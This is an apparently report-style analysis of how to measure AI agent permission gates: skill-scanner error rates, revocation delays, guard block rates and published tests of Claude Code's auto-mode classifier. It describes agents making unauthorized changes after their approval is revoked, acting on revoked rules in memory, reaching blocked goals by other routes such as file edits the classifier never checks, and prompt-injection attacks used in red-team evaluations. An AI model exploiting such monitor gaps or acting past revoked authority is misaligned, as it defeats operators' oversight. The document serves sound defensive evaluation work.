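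Suppose, using invented error rates, that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly rejects 2% of harmless ones. In this collection, it would reject about 149 malicious skills and 1,964 harmless ones, so only 7% of its rejections would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the scanner could wrongly reject no more than about 0.15% of harmless skills.

The rejection rate in this example is 2.15%. It would fall only to 2% if every malicious skill disappeared and rise to about 2.3% if their number doubled, so a team watching the rate for signs of an attack would see almost no change.

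The conclusion assumes that 157 is close to the true number of malicious skills, but Liu and colleagues call it a lower bound. They reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, which their 60-second test had not set off. Another 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. If all of these were malicious and the sample was representative, the collection would contain about 4,100 malicious skills, or 4.2%. About two thirds of the same invented scanner's rejections would then be correct, if it caught dormant skills as reliably as active ones. But Liu and colleagues also say that most of the 605 skills that showed warning signs but were not confirmed as malicious were harmless tools, which is hard to reconcile with the 93.2% figure. More than half of the 157 also came from a single publisher, so one publisher can change the base rate considerably.

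Real scanners' error rates are just as uncertain, because they vary with the test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different configuration of the scanner flagged 1.1% of harmless skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. Another scanner, SkillFortify, flagged none of the 270 harmless skills in its developers' own test (*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, 2026), but 49.9% of those in *MaliciousSkillBench*. Its developers had artificially generated the harmless skills in their test, and acknowledged that real ones, which often run other programs and use the network, would be harder.

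Harmless skills can closely resemble malicious ones. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which scanner rules repeatedly flagged as data theft skills that read their own access key and used it to contact their own service. A scanner that looks only for a secret followed by a network call will flag harmless and malicious skills alike. Checking whether the destination matches the skill's stated purpose would clear many of these cases.

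Even when malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's flags can be correct if it raises very few false alarms. *MalSkills* (2026) reports on a detector that flagged 620 of 150,108 public skills, 400 of which manual review confirmed as malicious. About 65% of the flags were correct, although the confirmed malicious skills made up less than 0.3% of the collection. The 220 unconfirmed flags were 0.15% of the skills scanned. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the detector missed, so part of this precision may come from flagging only the most obvious cases.

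When a gate uses several scanners, its rejection rate depends on how it combines their verdicts. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three agreed on only 446. A gate that rejected any listing with at least one flag would turn down 39% of them, and a gate that required all three flags would turn down 0.7%. After weighting, the paper's reference judgments also marked about 24% of the listings that no scanner had flagged, so a clean result from all three does not prove that a listing is safe.

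A team can estimate how accurate its gate's refusals are by reviewing a random sample of them. The operations agent's 80 refused proposals are few enough to review in full. If second reviewers reversed 20 of the 50 automatic refusals and three of the 30 human ones, 23 of the 80, or 29%, would be false alarms. Most would come from the automatic checks, and the team could use the reason codes to find which rules to fix.

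## Revocation rates: what is taken back, how fast, and whether it stays revoked

Revocations can reveal mistakes that the gates missed, but only if the log separates them from removals that have nothing to do with mistakes.

### Why capabilities end

| Reason | Example | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| For cause | An operator withdraws the orders connector after the agent deletes live orders | The gate admitted something it should have refused, or the agent or tool changed later |
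| Routine clean-up | An operator removes the connector once the ticket closes | Somebody has started reviewing old access |
| Replacement | Version 2 of the connector takes over from version 1 | Developers are updating tools more often |
| Expiry | The credential lapses on a preset date | The team has shortened credential lifetimes |

A careless query can count expiries as revocations. In the invented June data for the operations agent, there are six revocations and 24 expiries, so counting every removal would make the total five times as high. The combined rate can also move in the wrong direction. If the team cut credential lifetimes from 30 days to seven, the rate would rise even though the agent held less unnecessary access. It would fall if operators stopped removing unused access and let it accumulate.

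Some systems withdraw capabilities as part of normal work, and these withdrawals are not evidence of trouble. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that receives access to one extra file for part of a task and loses it when that part is finished. An agent that behaved perfectly under this design would have all its temporary permissions revoked. Silverlock proposes removing capabilities automatically when an agent reads protected data. In one example, an accounting agent loses its connections to a payment processor and to vendor support every night, as soon as it fetches the settlement report.

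The reason code should record why somebody removed the capability, because the method of removal can be misleading. Replacing a connector because version 1 had a security flaw is a revocation for cause, even though the log also shows a new version. Replacing a connector that can delete orders with a read-only one withdraws part of a capability, and this can be for cause or routine.

### June's rate per capability-day

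All six revocations in June were of capabilities activated that month. They equal 5.5% of the 110 activations, but this percentage, like the unadjusted use rate in the funnel, does not account for how long each capability was active.

Capability-days correct for this. One capability that is active for one day contributes one capability-day, and June's 110 new capabilities contributed 1,500, or about 14 days each. The daily revocation rate is

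$$\lambda = \frac{6}{1{,}500} = 0.004,$$

or 4 per 1,000 capability-days. Another agent with six revocations among 110 capabilities but 6,000 capability-days would have the same 5.5% and a quarter of the rate.

To convert the rate into a share revoked within a given time, suppose that every active capability has the same chance $\lambda$ of revocation each day. The share that survives $t$ days is then $(1-\lambda)^t$, which is very close to $e^{-\lambda t}$ when $\lambda$ is small. The share revoked is

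$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad P(30) = 1 - e^{-0.004 \times 30} \approx 11.3\%.$$

Multiplying the rate by 30 gives 12%, which is slightly too high because it treats already revoked capabilities as if they could be revoked again. The 11.3% applies to capabilities that would otherwise stay active for the full 30 days. If every credential expired after a week, operators would revoke only about 2.8% before expiry.

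The constant-rate assumption fails when the risk of revocation depends on a capability's age. A connector with the wrong permissions may cause trouble the first time the agent uses it and be revoked early, leaving mostly sound connectors. Suppose that 700 of the 1,500 capability-days fell within a capability's first week, and that all six revocations did too. The rate would be 8.6 per 1,000 days in the first week and zero afterwards. The estimated share revoked within 30 days would then be 5.8%, about half of what the constant-rate formula gives.

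The error can also go the other way if the agent uses some capabilities only for month-end accounts, because problems with them may first appear after several weeks and June's data contains few capabilities that old. The team can compute separate rates for the first week, the rest of the first month and later. It can also use the Kaplan–Meier method from the funnel, which doesn't require a constant rate, with revocations in place of first uses. With only six revocations, any of these estimates will be rough.

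The rate also depends on which capabilities the team includes. The agent's older capabilities contributed roughly 8,600 capability-days in June and had no revocations. Including them would lower the rate from 4 to about 0.6 per 1,000 capability-days. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes newly admitted capabilities. For revocations for cause, it may be even better to count days from first use, since a capability the agent never uses has little opportunity to cause trouble.

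### Zero revocations and sudden bursts

A month without revocations may mean that the gate admitted only sound capabilities, or that nobody checked. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent for it has lapsed, and that there is commonly no mechanism to detect this.

The number of reviews helps distinguish between the two explanations. Zero revocations is some evidence of good admission if there were 200 reviews, but not if there were none. The log therefore needs an entry for every review, including those that end with "keep". The team could also test whether reviewers notice excessive permissions by giving a test agent a few obvious ones.

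A burst of revocations can also come from the review process. If nobody had reviewed old access for a year, and an auditor then checked 200 capabilities in a day and revoked 20, the monthly chart would jump even though the agent's behavior had not changed. The 10% revocation rate reflects access that built up over the whole year, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the month of the audit. Recording what prompted each revocation, such as an alert, a complaint or a scheduled audit, makes these bursts easy to recognize.

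### Three delays

When a capability is revoked for cause, the revocation rate matters less than how long the problem lasted. Three delays make up the period from the capability's activation to the end of its effects.

| Delay | Start | End | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Activation | First sign of trouble in the log | The admission gate |
| Second | First sign of trouble | Decision to revoke | Detection |
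| Third | Decision to revoke | Last moment at which the capability works | Enforcement |

Suppose the agent's orders connector became active at 09:00 on 3 June and deleted a live order at 09:00 on 10 June. An operator decided to revoke the connector at 09:00 on 12 June, but a nightly job that the agent had created used it once more at 02:00 on 13 June. The delays are seven days from activation to the deletion, two days from the deletion to the decision, and 17 hours from the decision to the last use. If the credential service had confirmed the revocation within a minute of the decision, a team that measured only to that confirmation would have reported the third delay as a minute or less.

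A short first delay suggests that the problem already existed at activation, so a better gate might have caught it. A long one could mean that the problem developed later, for instance through a change to the tool, or that the agent rarely used the faulty part, so the team should also record the time from first use. It should date the first sign to the earliest log entry that shows the problem, even if nobody noticed it then. Otherwise slow detection would make the first delay look longer and the second shorter.

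The first two delays can be measured only for problems that someone eventually found. A team with poor detection may find only the obvious ones, so its median delays will look misleadingly short.

The end of the third delay is the hardest to establish. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why common signs that an agent has stopped don't prove that its authority has ended.

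| Sign | What it confirms | What may still take effect |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | It accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work in progress and messages already sent to other services |
| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and credentials it created |
| The issuer revokes a token | It no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from the token, cached permissions and accepted work |

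The tests used an action that a worker process had already scheduled. The action still took effect in both runs where the software only acknowledged a cancellation, and in a run where the software stopped issuing new authority but the target had no check of its own. The action failed in both runs where the target rejected anything that relied on the old authority. The tests ran on a local machine without outside providers, so they show where enforcement has to happen but not how long real services take to apply a revocation.

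Zhu and Wang also keep "indeterminate" separate from "stopped" and "not stopped", so their software never treats a provider's silence as success. A team that measures the third delay should do the same and report how many revocations it could not confirm. Silverlock's design offers one way to confirm a revocation. When it removes a capability, every component that enforces permissions must acknowledge the change, and a missing acknowledgement blocks the release of the protected data. The time of the last acknowledgement is then a reasonable end point for that delay, as long as no route bypasses those components.

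Without such a design, the team can test the revoked capability at intervals with a harmless, labeled call. If a call succeeds at 14:05 and fails at 14:10, access through that route ended in between. The agent's own calls are less informative, because if the agent doesn't try the capability after a revocation, they provide no evidence that the revocation worked.

### Credentials, sub-agents and jobs left behind

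Before an operator revokes a capability, an agent may have used it to create others, called dependent capabilities. For example, the agent could have used the orders connector to create a sub-agent, the nightly job and a second credential for reports, each of which might keep working after the operator revokes the connector.

Zhu and Wang's software for acquired resources checks a capability's ancestry at every use. The capability works only while everything it came from is still valid, so withdrawing one credential also disables whatever the agent derived from it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another existing scheme, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still live. Once the proofs stop, its descendants automatically lose their authority after a limited "zombie window". The maximum length of this window depends on assumptions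 about timing and keys, but the team can compare it with the revocation delay they measure.

Expiry can similarly limit a single action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an approval service that issues a single-use reservation for one exact change. The reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is revoked, but only until the reservation expires. A five-minute reservation would therefore add at most about five minutes to the third delay, ignoring differences between the services' clocks.

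Withdrawing everything downstream isn't always right, because a sub-agent can have more than one source of authority. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent authorized by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Traditional certificate revocation withdraws a whole credential, but an operator may want to end only the billing agent's delegation. Shutting down the task agent would interrupt legitimate scheduling work, while leaving it running could let it finish billing work that is no longer authorized. Zhu and Wang let a shared worker continue only after the software has explicitly moved its remaining work to the source that is still valid.

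For each revocation, the team can report how many dependents existed and how many it confirmed closed, found open or could not check. It should also record any dependents it cut off by mistake. One decision can withdraw many capabilities, so decisions and withdrawals need separate counts. If June's six revocations covered one faulty credential and five capabilities derived from it, the team made one decision about one problem, and the rate of 4 per 1,000 days would exaggerate how often problems arose.

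### Use after revocation

The most direct test of a revocation is whether anything can still use the capability. From the moment of the decision, the team can count the attempts by agents, sub-agents and scheduled jobs to use it ($U_a$) and the number that succeed ($U_s$). Any success shows that enforcement failed or had not yet taken effect.

Suppose 12 attempts are made to use the orders connector after its revocation, and three succeed. If all three fall within the first minute, the likely cause is the normal delay in spreading the revocation. If they happen a week later, there may be a second copy of the credential. The share $U_s/U_a$ is 25% in both cases, so the team should also report the time of the last success. It should take successes from the target system's log and time each one by when the call took effect, so a call that starts just before the revocation and deletes an order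 just after it counts as a success.

Attempts don't necessarily mean that the agent is defying the decision, because the agent may not know about it. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while their approval, and the conditions behind it, still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. In some runs the agent got no signal, in some it got a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the change without authority when the service didn't check authorization.

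| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because they exclude runs that its provider refused. A notice nearly eliminated unauthorized changes for three models. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models checked it in half of their runs or fewer. In runs with a notice, 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. A log of attempts should therefore show whether and when the agent learned of the revocation.

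Checking permissions at the target system blocked revoked actions whether or not the agent knew about the revocation. In a set of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did two tasks twice. When the publishing service didn't check the permission, all 12 runs published to production. Their code passed its tests, so a team that tracked only whether the code worked would have counted these unauthorized releases as successes. When the service did check, no runs published to production, and 11 published to a staging system that the instructions named as an authorized fallback.

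### Revoked rules in an agent's memory

A rule stored in an agent's memory is harder to withdraw than a credential, because no target system checks whether the rule is still valid. Many memory systems keep an outdated rule and mark it as revoked so people can see the history. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether the mark stops an agent from following the rule.

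The experiments covered five memory systems, nine models and nine scenarios. In one scenario, an old rule let a software release go ahead with one reviewer, and a newer rule forbade this. In the main test, the memory held both rules, with the old one marked as revoked where the system allowed it. An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

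Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the revoked rule along with its replacement, and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Agents received the text of both rules but not the mark showing which had been revoked, so they couldn't tell which one was current. They took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials on these two systems, or 43%. An instruction to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37%. When the system filtered out revoked rules before the agent saw them, the rate fell to zero.

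The 43% isn't an estimate for memory systems in general. Mem0 filters out expired records by default, and it exposed the old rule only because the researchers switched the filter off. With the filter on, there were no unsafe actions in 810 trials. Graphiti, however, returned revoked rules under its default settings. The systems also often failed to record a revocation when they had to infer it from ordinary text stating the change. Graphiti marked the old rule as no longer in force in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six and the other three systems in none.

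A second agent usually failed to catch the error. In 354 of 810 runs on Graphiti, the first agent chose the unsafe action and saved its decision. A reviewing agent, asked separately what the policy required, then chose the same action in 341 of those runs (96%). When the first agent didn't save its decision, the reviewer still chose the same action 82% of the time, because its own search also returned the revoked rule. An AI reviewer's opinion is therefore not independent if both agents read the same memory.

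The saved decision can also influence later agents after the revoked rule is filtered out. Shen and colleagues gave agents imitation tools that recorded calls without carrying them out, and the first agent made a dangerous call in 62 of 360 runs. A second agent repeated the call in 42 of those 62. Filtering out the revoked rule reduced the repeats to 13, but some remained because the first agent's decision was a new record with no mark on it. The size of the effect depends on what the memory keeps. In a related test, 72% of the next agents acted unsafely despite the filter when the researchers saved unsafe decisions directly, compared with 7.5% when the researchers used Graphiti's normal process, which discarded most of these records.

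To apply the use-after-revocation indicator to memory, the log has to list which stored items the agent retrieved before each action. Retrieving a revoked rule then counts as an attempted use, and acting on it counts as a successful one. Notes that an agent wrote after reading the rule are the rule's dependents. If the operations team withdrew a rule allowing bulk deletion, it would also need to find notes such as "deleted 40 duplicate orders, as policy allows", which could lead the next agent to delete records in bulk too.

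## Guard blocks: how often actions are stopped, and what the agent does next

A guard stops single calls and leaves the capability in place, unlike revocation, which ends every use of the capability. In June, the guard on the invented operations agent blocked 150 of 5,000 guarded calls. Some of those blocks prevented harm and others stopped legitimate work, but the total doesn't show how many did each.

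### What a block count contains

Let $N$ be the number of guarded calls and $H$ the number of harmful ones, which here include unauthorized ones. If the guard stops a share $s$ of the harmful calls and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the number of blocks is

$$B = Hs + (N-H)f.$$

Suppose somebody examined all of June's guarded calls and found 40 harmful ones, of which the guard had stopped 30. The other 120 blocks were then false alarms. With these invented numbers,

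$$150 = 40 \times 0.75 + 4{,}960 \times 0.0242.$$

The guard blocked 75% of the harmful calls and 2.4% of the harmless ones. Only 20% of its blocks were correct because, as with the skill scanners, harmful calls were rare (0.8% of the total).

For the same reason, doubling the number of harmful calls to 80 would have raised the number of blocks only from 150 to about 179. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 2.4% to 3.0% would have had the same effect.

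In July, the number of blocks halves to 75. The table shows two invented explanations.

| Invented data | June | July, if the agent attempts less harm | July, if the guard is looser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful calls | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Caught | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Missed | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| False alarms | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Blocks | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 20% | 20% | 20% |

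The agent might have made half as many bulk deletions, both harmful and harmless, while the guard stayed the same. Or an engineer might have loosened the guard's rule to reduce complaints about false alarms, which also halved the number of harmful calls it caught. Misses fall from ten to five in the first case and rise from ten to 25 in the second.

Reviewing all 75 blocks wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because reviewers would find 15 correct blocks and 60 false alarms in both. The cases differ in the calls that the guard allowed, so the team has to examine a sample of those. If the log records the policy version, the team can tell that somebody changed the rule, but not how much harm the new rule lets through.

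Guards built on language models add a third source of blocks, because the model may fail to produce a decision that the software can read. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 160 requests, half of them authorized. Each operation appeared both with and without valid permission, so a reviewer couldn't do well by, for example, always refusing refunds. Any unreadable answer blocked the operation.

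One small model, asked to set out its findings and evidence along with its decision, gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 requests. In a separate run with the same instructions, none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because its answers were unreadable. Only ten of the 80 authorized operations went ahead. When software forced the answers into a fixed format, still no forbidden operation went ahead, and 71 authorized ones did. A team that counted only the forbidden operations stopped would see no difference between the two versions, so unreadable answers need their own reason code, as timeouts do.

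### The error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic and outside researchers have both measured the errors of the guard in Claude Code's auto mode, and their results differ widely. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that can't change anything run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the user's project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is a language model.

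The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews that action with step-by-step reasoning. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They don't receive the tools' outputs either, since those may contain planted instructions.

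In March 2026, Anthropic reported these error rates.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overreaching | Harmful calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the false-alarm rate to about a twentieth but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

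The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a wide 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to miss the same things, the true miss rate is higher.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from far more data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include the file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If 80% of the calls skipped it, the 40 false alarms would be 2% of the calls it checked.

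Assuming both figures are right, about half of the blocks would be correct if one call in 200 were harmful, but only 17% would be correct if one in 1,000 were.

### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorized actions. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as canceling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. The user's aim was always clear, but the exact targets were often vague. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked in an isolated environment that contained both items it was allowed to change and similar ones it had to leave alone.

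The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The researchers had listed in advance the targets each request authorized, and a language model graded the actions against those lists. A person checked 50 of the grades and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unauthorized actions attempted | Of these, blocked | Authorized actions attempted | Of these, blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancel jobs | 32 | 15 | 57 | 6 |
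| Delete old files | 84 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Delete code branches | 22 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Restart services | 4 | 1 | 40 | 13 |
| All tasks | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

The 49 blocks divide as in the formula:

$$49 = 142 \times 0.190 + 111 \times 0.198.$$

Overall, auto mode stopped authorized actions about as often as unauthorized ones, so in this test a block was almost no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authorization. The results varied by task, however. When the agent was canceling jobs, auto mode stopped 47% of the unauthorized actions and 11% of the authorized ones. When the agent was restarting services, most of the blocks were mistakes.

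Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never checked. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files inside the project, and 51 of those edits were unauthorized. The files held the records of jobs and stored data, so editing one could have the same effect as running a command. Ji and colleagues attribute these edits to the agent using whatever tool was available when the expected command was missing, not to deliberate evasion. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones.

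The remaining gap between 70% and 17% probably reflects the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents during ordinary work that stood out enough for somebody to object. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to work out the exact scope of a vague request. They call their test a measure of sensitivity to the workload and warn against comparing its miss rate directly with Anthropic's. A company whose users often give vague instructions about shared systems should expect more misses than Anthropic found. However, 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary coding.

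The setting also affected the number of blocks. Auto mode blocked 14 of 132 actions in low-risk settings, such as a development queue, and 35 of 121 in high-risk ones, such as a production queue. Unauthorized attempts rose only from 67 to 75, but false alarms rose from six to 16. The operations agent's guard might likewise block more calls if the agent moved from a test database to the live one.

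### Changes since March

Anthropic has changed the classifier since these tests. It reported in August 2026 that the classifier now receives more information about the code repository, including whether an upload's destination is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. There are also now some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve.

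Some of these changes followed attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all attacks, including the shared ones, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

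The results on the withheld attacks are good evidence that the classifier improved on more than the examples it was tuned for. But they come from Anthropic's own summary, which doesn't report the false-alarm rate after the changes. The classifier may miss fewer attacks because it became stricter, which would also make it block more legitimate work. The attacks were also deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't show how auto mode would now handle the ambiguous requests in Ji and colleagues' test.

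Testing a guard requires an agent that attempts harmful actions, as another evaluation shows. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, using instructions hidden in content the agent read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was still 0.09%, less than one attempt in 720. The models almost always resisted the attacks without help, so the test reveals little about how many harmful calls the classifier would have caught.

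The same evaluation was more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer agent, Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, because full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

The mix of users has also changed since auto mode became the default on some plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283, terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default, so a change in the overall block rate after that release could come from users new to auto mode.

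### Denials in one session out of ten

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, describes how three companies use auto mode. A team at Gusto, a technology company, found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work" without holding up legitimate tasks.

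False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If each check of a harmless call has a probability $f$ of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the share of sessions with at least one block after $m$ checks is

$$1 - (1-f)^m.$$

At Anthropic's reported rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checks has a probability of

$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 9.9\%.$$

So if sessions averaged around 26 checks, about 10% of them would contain a denial even if the agent never attempted anything harmful.

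This calculation doesn't show that Gusto's denials were mistakes, because it depends on the number of checks per session, which Vorwerck doesn't give. With five checks, false alarms would affect only 2% of sessions, and most of the 10% would need another explanation. With 100 checks, they would affect 33%, so the 10% would suggest that Gusto's false-alarm rate was well below 0.4%. The 0.4% also comes from different users and an earlier version of the classifier.

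The figure of 26 checks per session assumes that false alarms are independent. But if the agent retries a harmless command after a block, the classifier will probably block it again. False alarms then cluster in fewer sessions, so reaching 10% would take more checks per session.

One Gusto engineer said that when auto mode stopped him, the reason made sense. That supports the company's interpretation, but only for the blocks he remembers. A blind review of a random sample of denials would be better evidence. If 60 out of 100 were correct, the classifier would be useful. The share of sessions with a denial doesn't measure whether the denials were correct.

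Other controls at these companies also affect the figure. Gusto limits its agents' permissions and filters some of their tool traffic before it reaches auto mode, so the classifier may never receive some of the most dangerous calls. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid certain deletions in their settings. Garner Health's platform engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, so some of his denials reflect a preference about communication rather than a danger. These three sets of users could have very different denial rates with the same agent and classifier.

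### How a guard's design affects the rate

#### Thresholds

The 37% of evaluations that *Springdrift* modified or rejected depended partly on its thresholds. Its safety checks score how far an item departs from a set of requirements. For each requirement $i$, they multiply its importance $w_i$ by the size of the departure $x_i$. They then divide the total by the largest total possible:

$$D' = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\text{maximum possible total}}.$$

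By default, the software sends an item back for modification at a score of 0.35 and rejects it at 0.55. The email component uses stricter thresholds of 0.30 and 0.50.

In one worked example, an email containing debugging output reveals internal web addresses and system details, and scores 0.51. The software rejects it under the email thresholds but would only request changes under the default ones. If the developer raised the email rejection threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, rejections would fall and modifications would rise, even though the agent was writing the same emails.

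The 37% covers incoming prompts and finished replies as well as tool calls, and the published total doesn't separate them, so it can't be used as a block rate for tool calls. A team with several checkpoints should compute a rate for each, because an error in screening incoming messages could otherwise look like a change in what the agent attempts.

#### Information about effects

A guard that receives only the text of a command may be unable to tell harmful calls from harmless ones. For example, `make clean` usually deletes temporary files, but what it does depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command damaged the user's files. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command, but the tool that the command ran was harmless.

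The guard Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A language model then receives a short report of what the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which connections it attempted. If the model approves, the software keeps the result. If not, the software restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and asking it to predict the effects did not change that figure. With the report of what had actually happened, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins and 84.3% of the dangerous commands. Better information can reduce both kinds of error, whereas changing the threshold usually reduces one by increasing the other. A team that installed such a guard might see its block count fall sharply because false alarms had nearly disappeared, even though the guard was stopping more dangerous commands.

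Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier. It blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent. These figures don't measure the error rate of the product Anthropic sells, which uses a different classifier model. The researchers also designed the tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. Running a command in a copy first is safe only if its effects stay inside the copy, because no software can take back an email or a payment.

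#### History

Guards also differ in whether they consider what the agent did earlier. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent requested 500 financial transfers, each acceptable on its own. A guard that judged each request separately approved all 500. A guard that used the same scoring rules but also kept a record of earlier requests approved two without human involvement. It began referring requests to a person after three actions and refusing them after 11.

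The agent's requests were identical, so the guard's design accounts for the whole difference. A burst of transfers could be a theft or a payroll run, and the experiment doesn't include the information needed to tell which. We therefore can't conclude that the second guard prevented 498 harmful transfers.

Using history can also cause new false alarms. In an earlier version of the protocol, frequent harmless operations in one setting raised the agent's risk score everywhere, so the guard refused unrelated requests that a guard without memory would have allowed. Fernandez fixed this by counting repetitions separately for each combination of agent, capability and resource. In a log, such a block would look odd because its cause would be the agent's earlier work elsewhere.

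Counting by agent also means that ten agents working on the same resource get 20 approvals between them, two each. If a company split the operations agent's work among ten sub-agents, the number of blocks could fall even if the total activity stayed the same.

Fernandez also describes guards that remain active but never block anything because earlier controls have removed every situation in which they would. This could also explain a month with zero blocks. One remedy is to test the guard on a set of hypothetical forbidden requests, much like the daily test call for detecting a disconnected guard.

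#### A second guard

Adding a guard that must also approve each action can only increase the number of blocks. Jing and colleagues also tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests taken from public examples. The best reviewer wrongly approved one request. Adding a second reviewer prevented that error but also blocked 171 authorized requests that the first had allowed. A team might accept this trade for wire transfers, where one mistake can be very costly, but it would make little sense for reading order statuses.

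### What the agent does after a block

The agent's next step is often more informative than the block. Five outcomes cover most cases.

| Outcome | What happens next | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Safer alternative | The agent continues the task without the effect that the guard objected to | The reason for the block was clear and another method existed |
| Repeated attempt | The agent makes essentially the same call again | The reason was unclear, or the agent is stuck |
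| Same goal by another route | A different call would have the effect that the guard objected to | The agent is overreaching, or treats the block as a technical fault |
| Request to a person | The agent asks the user to approve the action or choose another | The user's instructions were vague, or the guard is too strict |
| Stop | The agent makes no further attempt | The agent accepted the refusal, or gave up on a legitimate task |

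An analyst has to compare the effects of an agent's actions, not just the commands, to tell whether it chose a safer alternative or pursued the same goal by another route. Suppose the guard stops the operations agent from deleting 40 orders at once. The agent might check each order and delete only the three it can confirm are duplicates, which is safer. Or it might delete the same 40 one at a time. Both would appear in the log as single deletions within the permitted limit. The analyst has to check how many of the 40 orders the agent later deleted, and whether it checked them first.

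Even that may not settle what the agent should have done. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that the agent continued with another approach after several refusals, and that it was unclear whether the agent still respected the intended boundary. Finding another method is often what the user wants, for example when an agent completes a task without opening a sensitive file. But it is overreach if the user objected to the goal itself. The guard's reason code should therefore name the effect that led to the block, such as "deletes unverified orders", because a code like "bulk deletion" describes only the method.

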